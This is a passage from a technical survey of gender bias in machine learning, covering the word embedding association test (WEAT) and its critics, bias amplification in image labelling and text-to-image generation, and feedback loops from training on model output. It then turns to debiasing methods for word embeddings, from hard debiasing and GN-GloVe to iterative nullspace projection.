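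The bias score is the net effect of articles that push it in opposite directions. Removing a small group from one side, such as a thousand articles, can reverse the score even if the association is widespread in the rest, so the reversal doesn't show that the embedding learned its stereotype only from those articles.

The high concentration also comes partly from the word lists. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*, because *astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words in their sets. A rare word appears in few contexts, so a handful of articles can move its vector a long way, and WEAT gives that word as much weight as a common one. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this weakness to manipulate a score. They confirmed that the science and arts words moved along a gender axis when they deleted articles, but they built the axis from the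 same male and female terms. That check does not show whether other science words, such as *biology*, would have moved too.

### When the choice of words decides the result

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed that a tester can get a desired result from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) by choosing the attribute words. The paper compared *door* with *curtain*, two words with no obvious gender. *Door* had the more male association when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but the more female one when they were *man* and *woman*. The effect size was 2, the maximum, both times.

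With only one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however close the two words' scores are. It is the difference between the scores divided by their standard deviation, which for two scores is half the distance between them. Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe the results for *door* as highly statistically significant, with a p-value of zero. But two words can be divided into two sets in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5, and a zero is very weak evidence. This example does not invalidate the tests by Caliskan and colleagues, which used between 6 and 32 words in each set. It does show that replacing a word with a near-synonym, such as *man* with *masculine*, can reverse the result.

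Their other objection applies to sets of any size. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 2 and has the same dot product, 2, with the vectors for *he* and *she*. If the vector for *he* has length 5 and the vector for *she* has length 4, the cosines are 2/(2 × 5) = 0.20 and 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25. The word then appears to have a female association only because *he* is more frequent. The problem often goes unnoticed with gender because pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common in most corpora, but sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words have no such natural balance.

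Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proofs support only the weaker claim that WEAT can show an association where the corpus has none, and they cover only attribute sets containing one word each.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on particular words. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) tracks the gender associations of words for home, work and politics. It recalculates each year's score many times, each time with new lists drawn at random from the original ones, so that some words appear twice and others not at all. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on individual words, but the procedure cannot make up for words missing from the original lists.

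Hand-picked lists also limit which biases a tester can find. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who does not think to test for caste and so misses associations with certain Indian surnames. The paper's method generates tests automatically from names and the embedding itself. Crowd workers found most of the resulting associations consistent with human stereotypes.

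### RIPA and whether embeddings exaggerate the corpus

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement for WEAT called the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words such as *man* and *woman*, with vectors x and y, the score of a word w is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / length of (x − y)

This measures how far w extends along the line between the two words. For several pairs, RIPA uses the line along which their differences vary most, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for the gender direction. RIPA does not divide by the length of w or the separate lengths of x and y, so a difference in frequency between x and y cannot distort the score in the way described above.

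If word2vec fitted its table perfectly, RIPA would be proportional to ln [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ], the log ratio that GloVe also uses. One can calculate this ratio directly from the corpus, which makes it possible to compare the association in the text with the association in the vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues did so for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, with ten gender pairs. These are the average strengths, regardless of direction:

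| Group of words | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as *nurse* | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 random other words, such as *speed* | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The embedding nearly doubled the gender association of stereotyped words and more than doubled that of words gendered by definition. Random words stayed about the same, so it did not exaggerate gender in general. *Nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values are female. Some words moved toward male instead. *Doctor*, slightly female in the corpus, came closer to neutral, and *architect* switched from slightly female to slightly male.

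Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to shared neighbours. *King*, for example, occurs near *man*, and the two words share many other neighbours. Because the vectors compress the counts, these shared neighbours can move *king* closer to *man* than the co-occurrence of the two words warrants.

The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its direction. Putting the corpus and embedding on the same scale required estimating two constants, and different values would have rescaled the corpus figures for all three groups. Such rescaling could not easily explain why only the random words stayed the same, but a selection effect might. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated from another word2vec embedding, so many were on the list because their vectors already had a strong gender component.

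RIPA has no significance test, because the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occurred together, and the vectors do not record those counts. It also needs attribute words that form natural pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the choice of pairs to matter little as long as their difference vectors were similar. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that the pairing can change the scores considerably when the words have no natural partners.

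### Uneven spaces and other languages

WEAT is still widely used, including on current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The target sets were 20 artificial job postings in agentic language, which stresses qualities such as ambition, and 20 in communal language, which stresses qualities such as care for others. The agentic postings were closer to male terms, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper presents this as indirect evidence about hiring, because the embedding models are separate from the chat models whose behaviour it tested.

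A recent criticism of WEAT is that it relies on cosine similarity, which works best when vectors spread evenly in all directions. In many models, they crowd into a narrow cone. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found that the average cosine between random vectors was 0.192 in a GloVe embedding and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When the average is that high, the scores for stereotyped and neutral associations differ only slightly. WEAT can still produce a large effect size, because d ignores the absolute size of the scores.

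Their remedy, called whitening, subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space, shrinking the directions in which vectors vary a lot and stretching those in which they vary little. Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after this correction. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance. Some effect sizes grew and others shrank, so earlier studies may have overstated some associations and understated others. Whitening also brought the similarities in the most crowded models closer to human judgements of meaning. This suggests that the corrected cosines are better in general, but no independent measure of bias exists to confirm the corrected WEAT scores.

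Tests designed for English can fail in languages with grammatical gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026), a study of Dutch, reviews the evidence. In German, the female form of an occupation usually ends in *-in*, and research on language models found that these forms were more strongly associated with words for women in every occupation, even those with equal numbers of men and women. The grammar produces this result whether or not there is also a stereotype. Grammatical gender also affects words for objects. In German and Italian embeddings, two nouns with the same gender are closer together than their English translations would suggest.

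### What harm a score represents

Even a reliable score would not show whether an association is harmful. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them on embeddings. They distinguished allocational harms, in which a system distributes resources such as jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans, stereotypes or ignores a group. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Another 23 gave a vague motive or none.

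Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite distant effects, such as unfair screening of job applications, as their motivation without measuring those effects. They criticize Brunet and colleagues for warning that embeddings could perpetuate "problematic biases in important societal contexts" without explaining what makes the biases problematic or whom they affect. They consider WEAT better grounded than most techniques because it draws on social psychology. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) notes that WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings can reproduce IAT results. Researchers later repurposed it as a predictor of bias in embedding spaces, through what the paper calls a "somewhat muddy logical journey".

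Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also argue that a stereotype can be harmful in itself, so researchers can justify measuring one without invoking a hypothetical hiring system. By contrast, in an early draft of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan reserved the word "prejudice" for biases with harmful consequences and held that prejudice can be identified only by those consequences.

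## How models exaggerate imbalances in their training data

Suppose two-thirds of the cooks are women in both a model's training photographs and a set of new photographs. If the model labels two-thirds of the new cooks as women, it reproduces the imbalance, but if it labels 84% of them as women, it amplifies the imbalance. Bias amplification means that a group and a label are more strongly linked in the predictions than in the training data. The data alone cannot explain this excess, so part of the cause must be how the model learns or makes its predictions. The word2vec vectors that Ethayarajh and colleagues compared with Wikipedia showed a similar excess for stereotyped words.

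### Choosing the likelier label

Suppose that 67 of the cooks in 100 images are women and 33 are men, but the images give no clue to the cook's gender, perhaps because only the hands are visible. A classifier that picks the more likely label will answer "woman" every time and be right 67 times. A classifier that answered "woman" at random in 67% of cases would preserve the ratio but get only about 56 right (0.67 × 67 + 0.33 × 33). Training a model for accuracy therefore favours the first strategy, which raises the share of cooks labelled as women from 67% to 100%.

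Most real images do give some clue to a person's gender. Suppose the cook's gender is obvious in 60 of the images, which show 40 women and 20 men, and impossible to tell in the other 40. The classifier labels the 60 clear images correctly and all the unclear ones "woman", so it counts 80 women instead of 67. The amplification shrinks as the number of unclear images falls, and a classifier that made no errors would not amplify at all.

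### Zhao and colleagues' image labelling study

In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured amplification in two models that predict several connected labels at once. One model described the activity in a photograph and who or what was involved, for example a woman cooking with a spatula. Its photographs came from imSitu, a collection gathered from the web, and covered 212 activities. The other model listed the objects in photographs from MS-COCO, a standard test collection, and predicted the gender of the person shown. Predicting labels together helps a model recognise a half-hidden spatula, because spatulas are common in cooking scenes. It can also make the model more likely to label a person as a woman because the person is cooking.

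For each activity or object, the bias score towards men is

b(activity, man) = images with the activity and a man / images with the activity and a man or a woman

The score towards women is 1 minus the score towards men. Amplification is the score in the predictions minus the score in the training data, for whichever gender had more than half of the training images. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images but 16% of the predictions, so the score towards women rose from 0.67 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.17.

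The average amplification was much smaller, at 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. It was larger where the training data were more lopsided, averaging 0.072 for activities in which one gender had at least 70% of the images. Some activities changed by much more than the average. For example, the share of men among people serving fell from 40% to 12%. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average reflects large increases in some activities rather than a uniform shift.

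To reduce amplification, Zhao and colleagues kept the trained models and constrained their predictions. Across the whole set of new images, the share of men for each activity or object had to stay within 5 percentage points of its share in the training data. Since this rule applies to the whole set, the program cannot check it one image at a time. Instead, it labels all the images and calculates the shares. If too many cooks are women, it slightly lowers the score for the combination of "woman" and "cooking" in every image, then labels them all again. Images in which "woman" had only a narrow lead switch to "man". The program repeats these steps until every share is within the limits or it has completed 100 rounds. This method, known as Lagrangian relaxation, had the following effect on the test images:

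| Measure | Activities, before and after | Objects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average amplification | 0.042 → 0.025 | 0.040 → 0.021 |
| Activities or objects outside the limits | 149 → 102 | 38 → 16 |
| Recognition score | 24.14% → 24.01% | 45.40% → 45.38% |

The constraints removed 40.5% of the amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss in recognition performance. For cooking, they raised the share of men only from 16% to 20%, and removing all the amplification would only have restored the 33% in the training data. The adjustment is the same for every image, so it can correct the total even if it relabels the wrong people.

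### Separating the two directions of influence

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the predictions for objects and found a simpler remedy. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They adjusted the threshold for "man" until the overall share matched the true figure, and average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most objects in MS-COCO appear more often with men than with women, so a general tendency to predict "man" counts as amplification for nearly all of them.

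The large share of men also distorts the bias score. For example, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men, so ovens count as male under the score. But men make up about 71% of the people in the collection, so women are overrepresented among the people pictured with ovens. The model exaggerated this imbalance, lowering the share of men by 10 percentage points, and Zhao's measure counted the change as a reduction in bias.

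Another weakness is that the measure uses only predicted labels. If a model predicts too many combinations of "man" and "keyboard", it may be seeing keyboards that aren't there because a man is in the picture, or it may be mistaking women for men because they are near keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky therefore defined two measures. With A for the attribute (here gender) and T for the task (here recognising an object), they compare

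A→T: P(predicted task label | actual gender) − P(actual task label | actual gender)

T→A: P(predicted gender | actual task label) − P(actual gender | actual task label)

They reverse the sign of the difference if the gender and the task label occur together less often than expected by chance, then average over all combinations of gender and task label. A positive result therefore means amplification.

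In one of their examples, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. If a model labels the men correctly but predicts that 36 of the women are painting, the predicted rate for women is 90% and the actual rate is 75%, a difference of 0.15. The difference for men is zero, so A→T amplification averages 0.075.

The two directions gave opposite results for keyboards. The model found keyboards in 0.20% of images of men, when 0.32% actually had one. But it labelled 78% of the people pictured with keyboards as men, although the true share was 70%. The fault was therefore in predicting gender, so better keyboard detection would not have fixed it.

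Wang and Russakovsky also masked out the people in the images, which should leave a model less able to use gender to guess the objects. Amplification from gender to object fell from 0.001 to −0.005. Amplification from object to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had little besides the surroundings to guess gender from. Zhao's measure, which combines the two effects, nearly doubled from 0.010 to 0.019. A system that doesn't predict gender cannot have amplification from object to gender, and Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications need to predict it.

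Both measures compare a model's outputs with an existing imbalance, so the result depends on which data are used as the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, by having it choose pronouns for people in various occupations. Compared with an equal split between *he* and *she*, its choices had an amplification of 0.137. Compared with Wikipedia, part of its training data, the figure was 0.037. Compared with US employment figures, it was −0.125, which counts as reducing bias. A system with low amplification can still be unfair. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, showed almost no amplification by race, yet at realistic thresholds it wrongly classified people as high risk at very different rates in the two racial groups tested.

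### When amplification grows and shrinks

Photographs of people make it hard to isolate causes, because gender, clothing and surroundings vary together. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this by creating artificial groups. They took small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, randomly labeled half the kinds "positive" and the other half "negative", and trained networks to tell the two apart. They also inverted the colors of some images, so that inverted and normal images formed two groups. In a typical experiment, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion was unrelated to what a picture showed, but a network could use it as a shortcut for predicting the label.

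There was no amplification when the groups were balanced, and none was possible when inversion predicted the label perfectly. Between these extremes, amplification generally grew with the imbalance until it was nearly complete. Other factors had less regular effects:

| Factor | Effect on amplification |
|---|---|
| Model size | Lowest at a middle size, higher for very small and very large networks |
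| Amount of training data | Lower with very little or a great deal of data than in between |
| Overconfidence (being right less often than the model's confidence implies) | Weak link: as overconfidence rose, amplification fell among small networks and rose among large ones |
| Stage of training | High at first, then falling as accuracy improved, with a slight rise at the end |

Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it cannot learn to recognise the objects well. A large network can learn to recognise both the objects and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. With very little data, a network may memorise accidental details and fail to learn the imbalance.

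More accurate networks did not always amplify less. Accuracy rose steadily with network size, even where amplification was rising too. Hall and colleagues also varied the strength of regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. The strength that minimised amplification was nearly three times the strength that gave the best accuracy.

Amplification depended most on whether the group was easier to recognise than the label. When the researchers swapped the two, making inversion the label and the objects the groups, the network reduced the imbalance early in training. They then blended two photographs, one showing the object to be classified and the other indicating the group, and varied how visible each was. The network amplified the imbalance mainly when the group photograph was clearer. This extends the cooking example, since a model that struggles to recognise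 the label will rely on an easier clue that goes with it. But all the experiments used two labels and two artificial groups, so the exact patterns may not carry over to images of people.

### How screening shrinks a minority

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied a task close to online recruiting. They collected 397,340 biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and removed the first sentence of each, which stated the person's occupation. They then trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. One used only which words were present, one averaged the words' embeddings, and one was a neural network that processed the words in order.

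A classifier's true positive rate for an occupation is the share of people in that occupation whom it identified correctly. The higher the share of women in an occupation, the more the gap between the rates for women and men favoured women, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

Such a gap makes a minority smaller. Among the surgeons in the test data, 14.6% were women, and the word-presence classifier identified 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. Out of 1,000 surgeons:

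| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| Correctly identified | 80 | 606 | 11.6% |

If a recruiter used the classifier to find surgeons, women would make up a smaller share of the surgeons it correctly identified than of the profession. If a second search drew only on those surgeons, with the same rates of correct identification, the share of women would fall to 9.2%, and after a third search to 7.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with the neural network, allowing the gap to widen as the minority shrank, and the imbalance kept growing. The simulation assumes that each round draws only on people selected in the previous one, which is not strictly true of real labour markets.

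De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much the classifiers relied on explicit signs of gender by removing first names from the test biographies and swapping words such as *he* and *she*. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of people when they used the word-presence classifier, 4.6% with the neural network and 12.2% with the averaged embeddings. They suggest that gender may help a classifier distinguish similar occupations with different gender imbalances, such as physician and surgeon.

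The researchers also trained classifiers on biographies without names, pronouns or titles. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same, but the gaps still correlated with the imbalance, at 0.71 to 0.74. Another program predicted a person's gender from the edited biographies with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Words such as *husband* and *women* were among the most predictive that remained.

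### Captions and prompts in image generators

Image generators amplify stereotypes less than they seem to. In the training data of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts, 25% of the images captioned with the word *engineer* show women, compared with 10% of the engineers it generates. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed that much of this difference comes from differences in wording between the training captions and the prompts.

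A test prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" does not mention gender, but about 60% of the sampled training captions did. Captions are also more likely to mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. The caption included a gender word for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones, the same reporting bias that makes *male nurse* a common phrase. For engineers, 40% of the images with a gender word in the caption showed women, compared with 10% of those without one. When the prompt left gender out, 10% of the model's images of engineers showed women, the same share as in the training images whose captions left it out.

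Seshadri and colleagues then compared 62 occupations, using four prompts and 500 generated images for each prompt. They measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated images and in the training images, and subtracted the second distance from the first. Amplification fell as the captions and prompts became more alike:

| Texts compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
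|---|---|
| Test prompts and all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Test prompts and captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Test prompts and the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Test prompts and similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions, used as prompts themselves | 0.68 |

Using similar captions also reduces differences in what a word refers to. Many training images captioned *president* show heads of companies or associations, while the presidents the model generates look like national leaders.

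The last figure understates the remaining amplification because many of the captions used as prompts specified a gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. With similar captions and no gender words, two of the four test prompts still showed statistically significant amplification. The mismatch explains much of the exaggeration, but users who write short prompts will still see pictures in which only one engineer in ten is a woman.

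### Training on other models' output

If a model's output becomes training data for another model, a small exaggeration could grow with each round. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this growth stops. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and training shifts the bias by at most δ compared with the data. The total shift then never exceeds

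(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for every human one. The formula assumes that only the labels change, not the photographs or prompts.

Whether δ stays small depends on how a model chooses its answers. A model that always picks the more likely label, as in the cooking example, makes the next dataset more lopsided. The ratio stays stable if the model instead gives each answer as often as it occurs in the data. When Taori and Hashimoto simulated feedback with the imSitu activities, gender bias grew considerably.

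Text generators usually choose words partly at random, which should limit the problem. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that they still over-represent the most common patterns in their training data, so a model trained on their output can learn an exaggerated version of the original bias. Models trained repeatedly on generated data can also lose quality and variety, which is known as model collapse, and research finds that rare cases disappear first. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) points out that severe collapse often results from experiments that replace all the human data in every round. It considers a gradual narrowing more likely, with the greatest losses for marginalised groups.

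Training on generated images does not always increase bias. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced 20% to 100% of the real images in a training set with images from Stable Diffusion. Some biases in the resulting models increased and others decreased. The researchers suggest that the real images may already have been as biased as the generated ones, and that blurred faces may have kept the models from learning demographic features.

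Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, had a small Google language model write new instructions based on its own earlier ones for three generations. They used embeddings to measure the share of instructions with a clear gender association. This share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% when they began with few such instructions and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% when they began with many. They conclude that bias settles at a level typical of the model, about 11% to 13%, but the second series was still well above that range when it ended. Counting stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations gave a different result, with measured bias rising from 20% to 34% in the first series and barely changing in the second. Because they never retrained the model, the experiment shows how its output drifts rather than what a new model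 would learn from that output.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did retrain a model, a small one from the Qwen family, on biographies from De-Arteaga's collection. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each occupation. In five further rounds, it wrote new biographies and then trained on them. It either continued the openings of real biographies or wrote complete ones after seeing three real examples. To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and a choice of two occupations, such as nurse or physician. They then combined the gaps between men's and women's true positive rates across all 28 occupations:

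| Training text after the first round | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written biographies only | 13.18 | 13.18 | 12.57 |
| Continued openings, same model retrained each time | 13.18 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Continued openings, restarting from an earlier copy of the model | 13.18 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Complete biographies, same model retrained each time | 13.18 | 18.82 | 13.45 |

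The comparison with human-written text shows that repeated training alone did not widen the gap. With continued openings and the same model throughout, the gap in favour of female nurses grew from 9 to 43 percentage points, and the gap in favour of male attorneys from 20.5 to 49. The overall gap began to widen in the first round, when the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had hardly changed. By the end, that score had fallen from 42% to 32%, but it also fell to 35% for the model trained only on human text, so most of the decline did not come from the generated biographies.

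The apparent recovery in the last row of the table came as the model got worse at the task. Its accuracy in choosing occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it scored 24.6% on the knowledge test, about the same as random guessing. A model that fails more often for everyone can have a smaller gap between women and men without treating either group better.

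## Removing gender from word embeddings, and what remains

After researchers found a gender direction, they could try removing it from words that should have no gender. The arithmetic is simple and leaves the rest of each vector almost unchanged. But other researchers soon showed that the rest of the vector contains enough information to identify which words were associated with a gender stereotype before the removal.

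### Hard debiasing

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* proposed a four-step correction called hard debiasing. The first step finds the gender direction, g, from defining pairs such as *she* and *he*.

The second step is to decide which words should be neutral. Stereotyped words lie along the gender direction just as words gendered by definition do, so the direction can't be used to tell them apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore listed the gender-specific words to leave unchanged. They searched dictionary definitions for terms such as *female* and *husband*, then checked the results by hand, which gave 218 words out of 26,377. They used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words in the full vocabulary and treated all the others as neutral. There is no right choice for some words, such as *nursing*, which can mean a profession open to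 anyone or breastfeeding but has one vector for both meanings.

The third step, neutralising, removes the gender component of each neutral word w and restores the vector's length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

The fourth step equalises pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. The algorithm averages the two vectors and removes the gender component of the average, which gives a vector ν. It then places the two words on either side of ν:

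ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

The words now differ only in gender, and by equal amounts in opposite directions. In this invented two-dimensional example, the first number is the gender component, with female positive, and the second stands for everything else:

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| *babysit* | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *grandmother* | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.47, 0.88) |
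| *grandfather* | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.47, 0.88) |
| Cosine of *babysit* and *grandmother* | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Cosine of *babysit* and *grandfather* | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Neutralising alone leaves *babysit* closer to *grandfather* than to *grandmother*, because *grandfather* has the smaller gender component. *Babysit* is equally close to both only after equalising. But equalising also erases legitimate differences, such as the use of *grandfather* as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that preserves more of the original distances, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

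After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 generated analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The correction did little damage. The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same, the vectors' agreement with human ratings of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 on one standard test and from 54.5 to 54.1 on another, and accuracy on an analogy test stayed at 57.0%. The drop in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence of success, because the generator selects pairs that differ along the line from *she* to *he*, which is almost exactly the direction the algorithm had removed.

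### Changing the training or the text

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that any mistake in sorting the words carries over into the corrected vectors. Their method, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors and reserves the last number in each one for gender. Training minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual error in fitting the neighbour counts. J_D falls as the last number in the vectors of male words such as *waiter* moves away from the last number in the vectors of female words such as *waitress*. J_E measures how far the remaining numbers of neutral words extend along the gender direction, and is zero when they are all at right angles to it. Users who do not want the gender information can drop the last number.

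In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 with ordinary GloVe, 0.052 with GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. In a test of which of four word pairs best matches *he* and *she*, it picked the pair gendered by definition 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard-debiased vectors and 80.2% for ordinary ones. But most of those pairs contained words from its training lists, and it scored 75% on 40 questions with pairs outside those lists. Its accuracy on a standard analogy test was 68.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary GloVe. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) notes that GN-GloVe also requires training from scratch, so it cannot repair an existing embedding.

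*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which corrects the text instead. For each sentence with a gendered word, it adds a copy with the gender swapped, such as "she is a doctor" for "he is a doctor". In the invented corpus used earlier, the counts of *nurse* near *she* and near *he* go from 400 and 100 to 500 each. *She* and *he* also become equally common, so *nurse* has the same PMI with each. When Lu and colleagues trained models on the original text, gender bias grew as the models' error fell. Augmentation counteracted this growth.

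The method roughly doubles the amount of training text and depends on a list of word pairs, which *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes as expensive to compile. A later variant avoids the doubling by swapping words in place with a probability of one half, and it also swaps first names. Word lists can also introduce errors. In an example from *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), a list turned a woman's "Bachelor of Science" into a man's "Spinster of Science". The paper's own language model avoided that error but changed the same person's Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing. Swapping is harder in languages with many inflections because, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains, one must also find and change every word that refers to the same person.

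### Stereotyped words stay together

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both define bias as a word's component along the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used other measures to test whether bias remained after correction. They left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled each remaining word male or female according to its position in the uncorrected vectors. They then tried to recover those labels from the corrected vectors.

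One test sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters by distance, without using their gender labels. Another trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the labels of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests. A third test counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had male labels and correlated that number with the word's original bias.

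| Test | Hard debiasing, before and after | Ordinary GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

After correction, *nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it still lay near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests, using first names such as *Amy* and *John* to represent women and men. The associations with family versus career, arts versus mathematics, and arts versus science remained statistically significant in both corrected embeddings.

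Stereotypes don't explain all of this grouping. The most male words included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, and sports terms would lie close together whoever played the sports. Likewise, *chemist* may have many "male" neighbours because it is near other science words. But this distinction may make no difference when a program learns from past decisions. Gonen and Goldberg see the greatest danger in programs such as CV classifiers, which could learn from biased hiring records to favour words typical of men's CVs without using the gender direction.

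### Why one direction is not enough

The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is the product of their gender components plus the contribution of their other components. The average gender component of an occupation in the Google News vectors is only 0.08, and 0.08 × 0.08 is 0.0064, so removing the gender component hardly changes the similarity between two typical occupations. Even strongly gendered words stay close. If *nurse* and *receptionist* have a cosine of 0.60 and gender components of 0.3 each, neutralising them lowers their cosine only to (0.60 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or 0.56. They remain close because they share many contexts, including some that are more common in text about women.

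Those shared contexts also make a word's old gender label predictable from other parts of its vector. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten hand-picked directions from GloVe vectors, each the difference between the vectors for two words, such as *she* and *he*. A linear classifier could still separate words formerly labeled male from those formerly labeled female with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions that a program had learned from the data, accuracy was 54.4%.

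Contextual embeddings also spread gender across many dimensions, as Klein and colleagues found in a Dutch BERT model. Even in a sentence meaning "she is a plumber", the vector for *plumber* often did not move to the female side.

### Blocking every linear classifier

Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender. The classifier bases its decision on how far a vector x extends along a direction w, so the method removes that component:

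x′ = x − (w · x) w / (w · w)

Removing the direction a classifier uses to predict gender makes that classifier useless, but a new one may find another direction that works. The method trains a second classifier on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no classifier does better than guessing. For GloVe vectors this took 35 rounds. Linear classification accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the two clusters almost completely lost their relation to gender. The three WEAT associations were no longer significant. Similarity ratings improved, and on one test their correlation with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

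Nearest neighbours changed much less. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its neighbours with the same bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A small neural network, which can combine numbers in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. But the type of nonlinear classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is poor evidence that the information is gone.

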